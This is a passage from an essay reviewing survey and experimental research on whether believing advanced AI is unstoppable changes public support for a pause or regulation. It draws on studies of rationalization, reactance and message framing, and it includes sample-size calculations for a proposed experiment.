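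In the 1980s, psychologists found that anti-nuclear activists tended to have more faith in political action than other people did, though campaigning may have given them that faith. Privacy scholars call it "digital resignation" when people want control over their personal data but think they cannot have it. Someone who accepts every website's terms may still want a strict privacy law, because one person's refusal achieves little and a law binds every company. Similarly, people may feel powerless over AI as individuals but think governments could control it.

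### Evidence about AI

The best available data on perceived efficacy and AI policy come from the mid-2023 survey analysed in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*. Its measure of "government trust" combines three questions: how far people trust governments as part of the AI system, whether governments have the power to regulate AI development, and whether they can enforce such rules effectively. The last two questions, and so most of the measure, concern perceived efficacy.

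People who scored one standard deviation higher on this measure showed 0.23 standard deviations more support for slowing AI down and 0.20 more for bans. These figures compare people with similar backgrounds and the same trust in AI companies and AI systems. When the analysis used only the question about trust, both figures fell to 0.09. So beliefs about what governments can do probably account for much of the relationship, as the futility argument implies.

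Without those controls, the correlation between the three-question measure and support for a slowdown almost disappears, at about −0.05. People who rate governments highly also tend to trust AI companies (a correlation of 0.50) and AI systems (0.39), and both kinds of trust go with less support for a slowdown (−0.27 and −0.37). Leaving background characteristics aside, the total is 0.23 − (0.50 × 0.27) − (0.39 × 0.37), or about −0.05. So in the population as a whole, people who think governments can control AI are no more supportive of slowing it down than people who doubt that they can.

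Perceived risk predicted support much more strongly. A one standard deviation increase in perceived risk went with 0.49 standard deviations more support for a slowdown and 0.59 more for bans. When the analysis included perceived risk, the figures for the government measure fell to 0.16 and 0.12. This suggests that poll answers depend more on how much people want protection than on whether they think the policy would work, which is plausible when people give up nothing by answering.

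The analysis adds the effects of risk and perceived efficacy, so it does not test whether danger matters less to people who think governments are powerless. The released data would allow that test. Showing which attitude came first would be harder, because people who want regulation may persuade themselves that governments can deliver it.

More recent polls suggest that many people support restraint without much confidence in the government. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) cites Fox News polls in which 36 percent of Americans were confident in January 2026 that the federal government could properly regulate AI, compared with 39 percent in 2023. Since well over half of adults back a pause in other polls, many of its supporters must lack that confidence. They may think the danger justifies trying a policy that is unlikely to work, or they may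 not have considered whether it would work. The Fox question also doesn't distinguish people who think Congress is incompetent from people who think no government could control AI.

A German survey shows how easily opinions about whether a rule is good can be mistaken for opinions about whether it will work. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed interviews conducted with 1,506 people in June 2023. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on what people thought of the European Union's planned AI rules. But the options were that the rules were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough, so the answers reflect the benefits and drawbacks people expected more than whether they thought the rules would work.

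People who give up on preventing something may try to adapt to it instead. *Prioritizing adaptation and mitigation in the climate movement* predicts that activists who have lost hope in cutting emissions will favour adapting to a warmer climate. Earlier climate research assumed that support for adaptation was unrelated to perceived efficacy.

Some people who discuss medical AI online have an attitude like the one expected of those activists. In *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems*, Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 6,514 Reddit posts from medical and healthcare communities and identified four attitudes to AI's risks: exploratory, cautious, sceptical and resigned. Cautious posters accepted AI on conditions such as a doctor's oversight. Resigned posters thought that technology, money and powerful institutions would decide how hospitals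 used AI. They emphasised adapting more than reducing the risks, and one advised others to "adapt as time goes on".

This shows that some people combine the two views, but not that one causes the other. Nayan and colleagues describe resignation partly in terms of adaptation, so the connection is partly built into the category. They also count as resigned some posters who thought the worries were premature because AI was still too weak to cause much harm, which is almost the opposite of thinking it unstoppable. The posts are also about AI in healthcare, where an individual nurse or patient has little say. Someone who writes that hospitals will adopt AI whatever the staff think may be right, and may still believe that a regulator could prevent it.

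## How people adjust their attitudes to what they think is certain

The belief that advanced AI is inevitable makes restraint look futile, and it could also change how people feel about AI itself. Psychologists have found evidence of two such changes, which would lead people to respond to talk of inevitability in opposite ways.

Rationalization means seeing an outcome as better because it seems certain. An accountant who hears that AI will inevitably take over much of the profession might start to think about the dull work it will remove. Reactance means opposing a restriction more strongly because it threatens a freedom. The same accountant might resent losing the option of working without AI and value that option more. A claim that AI is coming whether people like it or not could cause either response, since it presents the outcome as settled and denies people a say in it.

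Psychologists usually trace rationalization to one of two motives. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people find it uncomfortable when their beliefs, wishes and actions clash, so they change one to fit the others. According to system justification theory, people want to think their society is fair, so they look for merit in its arrangements even when those arrangements put them at a disadvantage.

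Rationalization would lower support for restraint because people would think there is less for a ban to prevent. In the futility calculation, they support a ban less because they think it is less likely to succeed. If a workable treaty came along, people who had only thought a ban hopeless would back it, but people who had come to like the idea of advanced AI would no longer see much reason to.

### Warming to whatever looks likely

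*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) reports a survey of 288 people in the week before the 2000 US presidential election. They were approached at San Francisco airport, a Palo Alto shopping mall and Stanford University's campus. Each person read one of five forecasts, supposedly from experts who had predicted the last four elections to within one percentage point. The forecasts ranged from a 51–43 percent win for the Democrat, Al Gore, through a 47–47 tie, to a 51–43 percent win for the Republican, George W. Bush. People then rated, from 1 to 9, how desirable each man's presidency would be for them.

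Supporters of both parties tended to adjust their preferences to match the forecast. Republicans liked Bush less when he seemed likely to lose, and liked Gore more when he seemed likely to win (p < 0.001 for both). Democrats liked Gore less as his chances fell (p < 0.05) and tended to like Bush more as his chances rose, though this second effect was weaker (p = 0.07). Kay and colleagues use the term "sour grapes" when people like something they wanted less because it looks out of reach, and "sweet lemons" when people like something unwelcome more because it looks likely.

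The 88 independents and undecided people did neither. Kay and colleagues had predicted this, because people who do not care about an outcome have no disappointment to protect themselves from. If people were just following the crowd, those without a firm preference should have been the easiest to sway. But party supporters differ from other people in many ways, and a forecast of vote shares also shows how many people support each candidate.

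A second study dealt with both problems. Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance of a change in tuition fees over the next three years. The change was either an increase or a decrease, and either very large or very small. Students rated a very large increase or decrease as more desirable when it was more likely, but the odds made no difference to their ratings of very small changes. Rationalization softened students' dislike of a large increase, but they still preferred decreases to increases.

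The stated odds changed students' expectations only modestly. Kay and colleagues gave the same information to another 183 students and asked them to rate how likely the change was on a scale from 1 to 9. The average rating was 4.3 among students who had read "20 percent", 4.6 for "50 percent" and 6.0 for "80 percent". Students' prior expectations mattered more. On average, they rated increases at 6.2 and decreases at 3.6. People who hear an executive call AI unstoppable probably discount the claim similarly.

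If people respond to advanced AI as these students responded to tuition fees, hearing that it is inevitable would lower their support for a pause. They would view AI more favorably because it seemed likely, and a pause less favorably because it seemed unattainable.

### Certain and almost certain

Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, tried to explain why psychologists had found both rationalization and reactance. Most research on rationalization concerned things that had already happened or definitely would, while research on reactance concerned restrictions that people could get round. In a well-known 1966 experiment, for example, people wanted a record more after learning they could not choose it as a gift, but they could still have bought it in a shop.

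Laurin and colleagues proposed that people rationalize a restriction that is complete, certain and permanent, and react against one that is partial, uncertain or temporary. Kristin Laurin reasoned in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They’re Stuck With* that fighting a rule nobody can change wastes effort, so people do better to give up. If they have a chance of beating the rule, wanting the forbidden thing more will motivate them to fight.

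In the first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing else. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third group read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. All the students then rated how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

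Compared with the control group, students who thought the law was certain viewed it more favourably (p = 0.04), and those who thought it was only likely viewed it less favourably (p = 0.06). Frequent drivers accounted for both results. Among them, the standardized effects were 0.41 for a certain law and −0.40 for a likely one. Students who seldom drove showed no clear effect in either case.

These students might have taken the wording as a clue to the law's merits, since a law that still faces a vote sounds more controversial. Laurin and colleagues tested this explanation with 258 American adults. All of them read about the dangers of using a phone while driving, and all but the control groups also read about a planned ban. Half read about the United States and half about India. If people were treating the wording as a clue to the law's merits, it should have affected both halves equally,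 but it made a significant difference only to those who read about their own country.

Compared with the control group, Americans who saw a ban where they lived as certain said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them (p = 0.02). Those who read that there was a small chance that officials would vote the ban down said it mattered more (p = 0.04), as did those who read that the chance was reasonable (p = 0.001). The answers of these last two groups did not differ significantly, so even a small chance of avoiding the ban seems to have been enough to provoke resistance.

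This conflicts with the tuition study, where students came to view a large fee increase more favorably even though it had only an 80 percent chance of happening. Both papers imply that people will come to accept an outcome they think is certain, but their results differ for an outcome that is only likely. One possible explanation, which neither paper tests, is that reactance requires a freedom to defend and some means of defending it. The fee increase would have cost students money without forbidding them anything, and they had no vote among the trustees. A phone ban would stop people from doing something they already do, and the participants had just read that officials might reject it.

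The 2012 results are also fragile. The first experiment had about 25 people in each group and the second about 32, and several of the differences were only just statistically significant. FORRT, an open-science group that keeps a register of replications, has no entry for the 2012 paper or the 2002 one, though it warns that a missing record is not evidence of a failed replication. The register's page for *Psychological Science*, which published the 2012 paper, lists 13 others from that year. Replications failed for eight of them, gave mixed results for four and succeeded for one. Researchers probably choose to repeat findings they already doubt, so this is not a fair estimate for the journal as a whole.

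Related studies do little to strengthen the evidence. In *Turning Restriction Into Change*, an experiment with about 110 people, two compulsory versions of an environmental initiative did not provoke significantly more reactance than a voluntary one, but a study of that size could easily miss a moderate effect. Vaidis and colleagues (2024) repeated one of the main experiments behind cognitive dissonance theory across many laboratories, and the replication failed. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) caution that this does not refute the theory, because the replication was designed to test only one experimental method.

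### Before and after an outcome becomes real

*Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) reports three field studies of real laws and elections that tested whether people rationalize an expected change more once it has happened.

Laurin began with San Francisco's 2014 ban on selling plastic water bottles. She surveyed 29 residents just before it took effect and 50 in the following week, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. The later group found the ban less inconvenient and less of an infringement of people's rights. But the samples were tiny, and the two groups were made up of different people. Laurin recruited them through Facebook advertisements, and the ban may have changed who responded.

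The next study followed 248 smokers in Ontario, which banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios in 2015. They all estimated what share of their smoking they did in those places, then 127 answered again two days before the ban and 121 two days after it. Those who answered before the ban gave much the same estimates as the first time, while those who answered after it reported having done a smaller share of their smoking there. They had apparently revised their memories to make the law seem less of a loss. This is an indirect sign of acceptance, and some may just have been reluctant to admit to smoking where it had become an offence.

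Laurin ran a larger and better test around Donald Trump's first inauguration. She preregistered the design and analysis, and surveyed the same 621 Americans three times: in December 2016, about a week before the January 2017 inauguration, and in the three days after it. After the inauguration, nearly twice as many people had become more positive about Trump as had become more negative. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that the shift extended to people who had preferred another candidate or thought he performed badly on the day. It also appeared among people who said they had learned nothing new about him. The result shows only the direction of the changes, many of which may have been small.

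Laurin thinks that an outcome feels more real once it is part of the present, and that people then put less effort into changing it and more into coping with it. If so, people would accept advanced AI more once it arrived than when it was only forecast as certain. Acceptance also varies by issue in her examples. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing* notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, while attitudes moved less after the Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage.

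Much larger studies have since found the same pattern for policies. Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025), in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, analysed survey data from 49,674 people and ran six preregistered experiments with 4,629 more. People showed more reactance to measures that change the rules for everyone, such as car bans and vaccination mandates, when the measures were still planned than when they were already in force.

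Their explanation is that people think mostly about what they will personally lose before a measure takes effect, but once it is in force, those losses become less prominent compared with the benefits to society. This doesn't require anyone to deceive themselves. Drawing attention to the benefits in advance also reduced the initial reactance. Research on British transport policy gives more qualified support. *Scoping review of public attitudes to government active travel interventions* found that support for some schemes, such as those limiting traffic, grew after their introduction, though not in every social group. The data from after the changes were limited.

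The 2020 US presidential election shows that people can also respond to an unwelcome outcome by rejecting it. *Cognitive dissonance might help explain why Republicans lost faith* (Dolan, 2022) describes a study that randomly assigned 1,672 Americans to answer a survey either in the week of the election, while the result was unclear, or in the week after 9 November, once the main news organizations had declared Joe Biden the winner. Of these, 1,236 completed it. Dolan reports that Republicans became less likely to see the election as legitimate as Biden's victory became clearer.

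This does not directly contradict the 2000 election survey, because someone can warm slightly to a winner and still think the count was unfair. Many Republicans may also have thought the result could be overturned, in which case it was not yet certain to them. People who hear that AI is unstoppable can similarly decide that the companies are exaggerating, or that nobody had the right to make the decision.

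### American opinion of AI in 2026

Applied to AI, the 2012 experiments predict that people who think it is certain will come to accept it, while those who think it is very likely but avoidable will resist it more. The "restriction" here is whatever AI would take from them, such as the option of a job or school without AI. The 2002 studies predict some acceptance in both groups. These predictions apply only to people who care about the outcome.

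Americans have not become more accepting of AI. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports that executives at several leading AI companies regard AI as just as inevitable as the rise of the internet, and that some were surprised to learn how unpopular it is. In YouGov's polls, the share of Americans with negative views of AI rose from 34 percent to just over 50 percent in the three years to May 2026. YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US* (2026) found that in March, 47 percent of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative and 16 percent mostly or entirely positive. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found that 42 percent expected a negative effect on the country over the next decade and 17 percent a positive one.

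The trend is less steady in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. Talk of inevitability could explain that pattern only if its influence had weakened and then recovered. Among adults under 30, though, the share rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026.

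Young adults have a great deal at stake because most of their working lives are ahead of them. If people mainly rationalized AI, this group should have become more favourable to it. Their growing hostility fits reactance better. It also fits a simpler explanation, that they expect AI to harm them, which doesn't require them to feel that anyone has threatened their freedom. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of under-30s who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 62 to 75 percent, and the share with at least some trust in businesses to use it responsibly fell from 30 to 20 percent.

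The polls suggest that rationalization is not strong enough to win Americans over to AI, but it may still have a weaker effect. Opinion might have become even more hostile if nobody had called AI inevitable. The polls also do not separate respondents who think AI is certain from those who think it is only likely, and the 2012 experiments predict that these two groups would respond in opposite ways. Experiments that vary how AI is described can test this more directly.

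Most Americans may belong to the group that would be expected to resist. Three-quarters of adults expect AI to equal human experts, but many of them may think this is likely yet avoidable. Laurin and colleagues point out that people's response depends on whether they perceive an outcome as certain. They suggest that citizens rationalize a government that seems permanent and become more willing to revolt when they see similar governments fall, as happened in the Middle East in 2011.

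Local campaigns against data centres may be having a similar effect on views of AI. Axios reports that companies cancelled a record number of data centres in the first quarter of 2026 amid local opposition. Each cancellation is evidence that residents can win, and by the logic of the 2012 experiments it should encourage others to resist. Residents also have other reasons to object, including electricity prices and the environment. Many could accept that AI is here to stay and still fight a particular data centre, because whether it gets built is still undecided.

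Advanced AI also has no start date, unlike the changes in these studies. The smoking ban and the inauguration had dates that everyone knew in advance, and the tuition change was due within three years. AI systems improve gradually, and experts disagree about which of them would count as advanced. People may never see a single moment when advanced AI arrives, so any acceptance might come slowly, as they get used to each new product. Laurin and colleagues also thought that some changes might be too sudden or too abhorrent to rationalize, even when certain. Their example was a government announcing that it would arrange all marriages. People who expect advanced AI to cause a catastrophe presumably put it in the same category.

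### Reactance to a pause

A pause would restrict people who want to build or use advanced AI, so they may react against it. Under Laurin and colleagues' definition, a pause should provoke reactance because it is temporary. It would provoke more if companies could evade it or the next Congress might repeal it. People might therefore resist a pause more strongly than a permanent, well-enforced ban. But the 2012 experiments varied only whether a law would pass, not whether it was temporary or permanent. A permanent ban would also harm developers far more, which could easily outweigh any difference in reactance.

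The reaction would probably come from a fairly small group. Students who seldom drove felt the same about a lower speed limit whether it was certain or only likely. Similarly, most people would lose little that they now have if companies stopped developing more powerful systems. Developers, investors and AI researchers would lose much more. Most of the researchers in the AAAI survey opposed a pause, though they had other reasons too, such as doubting that AGI was close.

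If Granulo and colleagues' findings carry over to AI, opposition to a pause or a licensing system would be greatest before it took effect. Laurin has concluded more generally that polls taken before a policy takes effect overstate the opposition it will face afterward. A legislator who waited for opposition to fade before voting for a pause might therefore wait indefinitely. But opposition could fall less after an AI pause than after a smoking ban. A smoking ban soon gives people cleaner air in restaurants, while the main benefit of a pause would be preventing a disaster, which its supporters would have trouble proving it had done.

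## What happens when AI is described differently in experiments

Nobody seems to have published an ideal test of whether believing that AI is unstoppable changes what people want done about it. Such a test would randomly assign people to read one of two texts about advanced AI. Both would describe the same system, arrival date, benefits and dangers, except that governments could stop the AI in one and nobody could in the other. Participants would then rate their support for a pause, licensing and preparation. Laurin and colleagues ran this kind of test with speed limits and phone bans. Researchers studying AI have instead varied how dangerous it sounds, how much it depends on people and when it will arrive.

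An experiment that describes AI as unstoppable would struggle to keep perceived danger constant, because the description may also frighten people. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,702 people, in which describing an AI as autonomous made it seem more threatening than describing it as sentient did. Autonomous AI is not the same as unstoppable AI, but both seem to be outside human control. People who read that AI is unstoppable might therefore be more likely to want a pause, out of fear, but less likely to think it would work. If these effects cancelled out, the experiment would find no change in support for a pause even though the text had affected people.

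### Runaway technology

Journalists often describe AI as a Pandora's box, a technology that may escape control and end in disaster. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested this description on 1,936 US adults in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group read nothing more, and another read that some people say AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". A third group read that AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, and a fourth read both sentences.

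Participants then gave their views on developing AI, public funding for AI research and banning AI. Bingaman and colleagues averaged the answers into a score from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more support for AI. The average was 2.59 after the optimistic sentence, 2.41 after the Pandora's box sentence, 2.55 after both and 2.50 after neither. Only the difference between the optimistic and Pandora's box sentences was statistically significant.

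Scores fell slightly after people read the sentence about runaway technology. If it had mainly made them resigned, they should have become less willing to ban AI, which would have raised their scores. But the sentence warns of danger without claiming that AI is unstoppable. The combined scale could also hide some resignation, since the warning might make a person both like AI less and see less point in a ban.

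Pictures affected support only in combination with the text. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who saw the Pandora's box sentence with images of murderous film AIs, and highest (2.70) among those who saw the optimistic sentence with images of Alexa and Siri.

An earlier experiment gives little support to Bingaman and colleagues' idea that longer or repeated messages might have larger effects. In *From Skynet to Siri*, Obozintsev (2018) gave students at a university in the eastern United States full articles built around the same two themes. Neither theme discernibly changed their opinions about AI, although an article combining both produced stronger positive emotions.

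*The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz, 2020) tested a message that the researchers called fatalistic. About 500 Americans with management experience advised on whether a company should adopt an algorithm for hiring or lending. Some first read the fatalistic message, an opinion article arguing that nobody can fully rid AI of bias. They recommended adoption less strongly than managers who read no article, by 0.28 standard deviations.

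The article does not seem to have made the managers fatalistic, so this result may not show that fatalism strengthens restraint. Cowgill and colleagues asked the managers to imagine that engineers had spent six months on the problem, and those who had read the article were not significantly more pessimistic about the result. They thought lawsuits and bad publicity were more likely, by 0.19 standard deviations, which may be why they turned against the algorithm. Managers could also avoid the harm by keeping human reviewers, whereas a citizen who reads that advanced AI is coming whatever anyone does has no equivalent option.

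### Showing the people behind AI

The largest set of relevant experiments comes from *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), by the FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that advises campaigners on how to talk about social issues. The institute surveyed 7,867 US adults in three waves between July 2022 and March 2023. In each wave, some people went straight to the questions, while the others first read one of several short messages, which had to stay on screen for at least 30 seconds.

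Two messages in the third wave explained that people are involved at every stage of AI. They choose and clean the data, design and adjust the system, monitor its results and decide how to use them. One message added that these people live in a biased society and that their biases affect the results. People who read these messages agreed less that AI does not need humans than people who read nothing, by 4.4 percent for one message and 6.2 percent for the other. One difference was statistically significant, and the other was only marginally significant (p between 0.05 and 0.10).

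That is modest evidence. The third wave tested 14 messages, so at the 5 percent level, chance alone would make at least one of them appear to have a significant effect on any given question about half the time. Each group had only about 225 people. Someone can also accept that AI needs engineers at every stage and still believe that nobody can stop it, because companies will always be able to hire more engineers.

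The survey also included measures closer to the belief that AI is inevitable. FrameWorks asked whether people were confident that "we, as a society, can reduce bias in AI", and asked similar questions about the government and corporations. It also asked about policies such as requiring audits of companies' training data. In the first wave, it asked how much people supported halting existing companies' use and development of AI until an independent ethical assessment was complete, which is close to a pause.

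FrameWorks published results on what people believed about AI and bias, but did not report whether the messages affected collective efficacy, policy support or views on the proposed halt. The messages may have had no effect on these, or FrameWorks may have chosen to report only the results on which it based its recommendations. FrameWorks had also dropped the question about a halt by the third wave, so nobody who read the human-involvement messages answered it.

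The second wave contained a better test of how a sense of shared control over the outcome affects support for policy. One message criticised companies for putting profit before the public. Another repeated that criticism almost word for word and then described a better future that people could create through collective decisions. FrameWorks compared each message only with reading nothing, so an analyst would need participants' individual answers to compare the two messages with each other.

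Making people less fatalistic about AI may not make them more likely to support a pause. FrameWorks' brief accompanying the experiments, also called *Framing the Social Implications of AI*, recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data and is not conscious as humans are. In focus groups and interviews, people who had argued that AI might one day take over seemed reassured by this definition and began to talk about AI as something humans can control. FrameWorks welcomed the change because it wanted people to concentrate on bias and injustice. Campaigners for a pause might not, since fear of a takeover is one of the main reasons to want a pause.

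The futility calculation shows how this could happen. Someone who rates a ban's benefit at 100, its drawbacks at 20 and its chance of working at 10 percent would oppose it, because the expected benefit is only 10. After reading the new definition, they believe humans are in control and raise the chance to 40 percent, but they also see AI as less dangerous and lower the benefit to 40. They still oppose the ban because the expected benefit, now 16, remains below the drawbacks.

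The evidence for this reassurance is weaker than that from the survey experiments. The focus groups involved 36 people, and neither they nor the interviews had a comparison group. The FrameWorks Institute has since given campaigners more definite advice. Its *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) tells them not to present AI as an unstoppable force, and asserts that separating AI from human intelligence "reduces fatalism and fear", without giving figures for either effect. The advice may be right, but FrameWorks has not shown that calling AI unstoppable lowers support for regulation.

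### Saying when AI will arrive

Another approach is to vary the date when AI is predicted to arrive. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults. Three groups each read an expert forecast that AI able to replace workers in a wide range of jobs, from software engineers to nurses, would arrive in either 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group read no forecast. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that earlier dates generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs, or more supportive of limiting automation, retraining workers or paying a universal basic income. Taken together, the three forecast groups were more concerned about technological unemployment than the group with no forecast, but Menon and Zhang found no difference in policy views.

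That combined comparison is the part most relevant to inevitability, since all three forecasts presented the technology as coming. Support for limiting automation should have fallen if hearing this made limits seem pointless, or risen if it mainly alarmed people. Menon and Zhang detected neither change.

One likely reason is that many participants did not believe what they read. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the forecasts barely changed people's estimates of when automation would take jobs, so the experiment reveals little about how believing them would affect people. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about job loss, and the researchers suggest that people may have found it more credible than a forecast of imminent upheaval.

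The study could also have missed a moderate effect. With about 610 people in each group, an experiment has a good chance of detecting an 8-percentage-point change in support for a policy that about two-thirds of people favour, but could easily miss a 5-point change. Giving a date for advanced AI is also different from saying whether people have a choice about it.

Zhang had found much the same in three earlier experiments, described in the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019). Making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. These results count against a simple version of the idea that people who expect AI to advance will want to prepare for it. However, they concern only government help for workers, and people may feel differently about preparing for accidents or misuse.

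### Fear, hope and regulation that works

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, by Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, deals more directly with perceived efficacy. Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that read an article about how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by escaping control. The fearful version covered only the risks, the hopeful version emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

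All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would license AI much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. Support was highest after the hopeful article, though the differences between the three were not statistically significant. The hopeful article's advantage seemed to come partly from making regulation look more effective and partly from being more credible. The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause. People supported a pause more if they felt more fear and less if they felt more hope.

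This suggests that the same message can affect people's views of licensing and of a pause differently. A reader who learns that experts are making progress on safety has a reason to think both that rules will work and that development can continue. An experimenter who wanted to make AI seem stoppable would have to avoid implying that it is already becoming safe. Otherwise the text might make people think a pause is more likely to work but want one less.

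The results call for a good deal of caution. Johanna describes the work as highly imperfect, with too many tests and too few firm hypotheses. The experiment randomly assigned the articles, but not participants' emotions or their belief that regulation works, so people who already favoured regulation may have been readier to think it effective. It also used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the hopeful article could explain its results.

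### How far a text can move opinions on regulation

Two experiments that gave people new reasons to worry about AI can help researchers planning the missing experiment estimate realistically how large an effect to expect.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) divided 2,142 Americans into three groups. One read a short text about AI's heavy electricity use, another read about how AI can save energy, and a control group read neither. Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100. The text about electricity use made people 29.4 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on the environment, but raised their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5.4 points. The text about saving energy made people 20.5 points more optimistic and lowered support for regulation by 4.2 points, though the drop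 in support was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

In both cases, policy views moved only about a fifth as far as the belief the text addressed. The same may happen with inevitability. A text could persuade many people that nobody can stop AI but barely change their support for a pause, because that support also depends on how dangerous they think AI is and how much they trust the government.

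Effects were larger when the text closely matched the policy. The positive text, which was about energy use in buildings, raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling systems by 15.4 points. An inevitability message should therefore change answers about banning or pausing advanced AI more than answers about regulation in general.

People's views on stopping AI can also move further than Brodeur and colleagues' results suggest. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), 29 percent of a control group supported a complete stop to developing and using AI, compared with 38 percent of people who had read about the use of AI to deceive voters. That is a large change for a short text, especially on such an extreme policy. But the text gave people a new example of harm. A message about inevitability would change only how preventable the harm seems, so its effect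 would probably be smaller.

The wording of the questions could also affect the results. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* has ready-made questions, including one on support for a global ban on data centres large enough to train smarter-than-human AI. That question names a means of enforcement, so it may remind participants that governments have a way to stop AI, just after they have read that AI is unstoppable. The survey also asks about support for public campaigns to slow AI down, which would be useful because a sense of futility should show up first in those answers.

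### How large the missing experiment must be

Researchers could reasonably look for a fall of 5 percentage points in support for a pause. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports 64 percent support for a pause. That would fall to just under 59 percent if a text lowered support as much as evidence of a policy's failure did in Reynolds and colleagues' pooled studies.

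Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that exists, while accepting a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none. For two groups with support of p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. If support is 64 percent in one group and 59 percent in the other, the required sample is 7.84 × 0.4723 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,480 people per group. Smaller effects require much larger groups.

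| Fall in support for a pause | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| From 64% to 54% | About 380 |
| From 64% to 59% | About 1,480 |
| From 64% to 61.5% | About 5,900 |

The last row matters because many readers will not believe the text. If the text lowered support by 5 points among readers it convinced, but convinced only half of all readers, the average fall would be 2.5 points and the experiment would need four times as many people to detect it. Researchers could use a pilot study to find out in advance which texts people believe. Measuring support on a seven-point scale would also help, because a yes-or-no question misses people who become less enthusiastic without changing their answer.

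Researchers could check that the text had changed the right belief by asking participants how likely advanced AI is with a ban and without one. The two estimates should be closer together among people who read that AI is unstoppable. The experiment should also have a control group that reads only the shared description of AI, so that researchers can tell whether one text lowered support or the other raised it. Three groups of 1,480 come to 4,440 people.

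Asking participants about several policies, and about AI itself, would help distinguish the possible explanations. The table shows what each explanation predicts for people who read that AI is unstoppable, compared with people who read that governments could stop it.

| Explanation | Support for a pause | Support for preparation | View of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pause looks futile | Lower | Same or higher | Unchanged |
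| People rationalize AI's arrival | Lower | Same or lower | More favourable |
| People react against losing the choice | Higher | Unclear | Less favourable |

A sense of futility should also leave support for licensing largely unchanged. In Laurin and colleagues' experiments on laws, even a small chance of escape provoked resistance, which suggests adding a group of participants who read that AI is very likely but still avoidable.

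The best way to account for fear would be to vary the level of danger described as well. Half of each group would read that advanced AI poses a moderate risk, and half that it could be catastrophic. Researchers could then measure the effect of calling AI unstoppable at each level of danger. They could also test whether warnings have less effect on people who think nothing can be done, as the futility argument predicts. Detecting a 5-point difference between the effects at the two levels would require nearly 12,000 people, about four times as many as a simple comparison of two texts.

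Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) recruited 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for an experiment on the politics of AI and automation. Neuroscience News describes three experiments in which a total of 10,800 people read headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of present harm or a benefit. Most participants worried more about present harms than about a future catastrophe, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Participants may therefore take a text about advanced AI seriously only if it describes a specific danger, such as an attack on a power grid.

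At least one new experiment on AI beliefs is planned or under way. Cornell University's review board approved *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* in June 2026. The study is designed to measure support for AI regulation among 1,500 participants, with 250 in each main group. Its public registration does not describe what participants will read. Even if one group reads that AI is unstoppable, groups of 250 are only large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 12 percentage points or more on a yes-or-no question about a pause.

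## "Someone else will build it": how the belief can make itself true

A voter's doubts about whether anyone can stop AI have almost no effect on whether anyone does, but a leading developer's doubts can matter a great deal, because its rivals watch what it does and set their own pace accordingly. If each developer races because it expects the others to race, their shared expectation makes itself true.

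The race argument is that we should build advanced AI because rivals will build it even if we hold back, and arriving second is worse than arriving first. Some American officials reasoned in much the same way about the hydrogen bomb in 1950.

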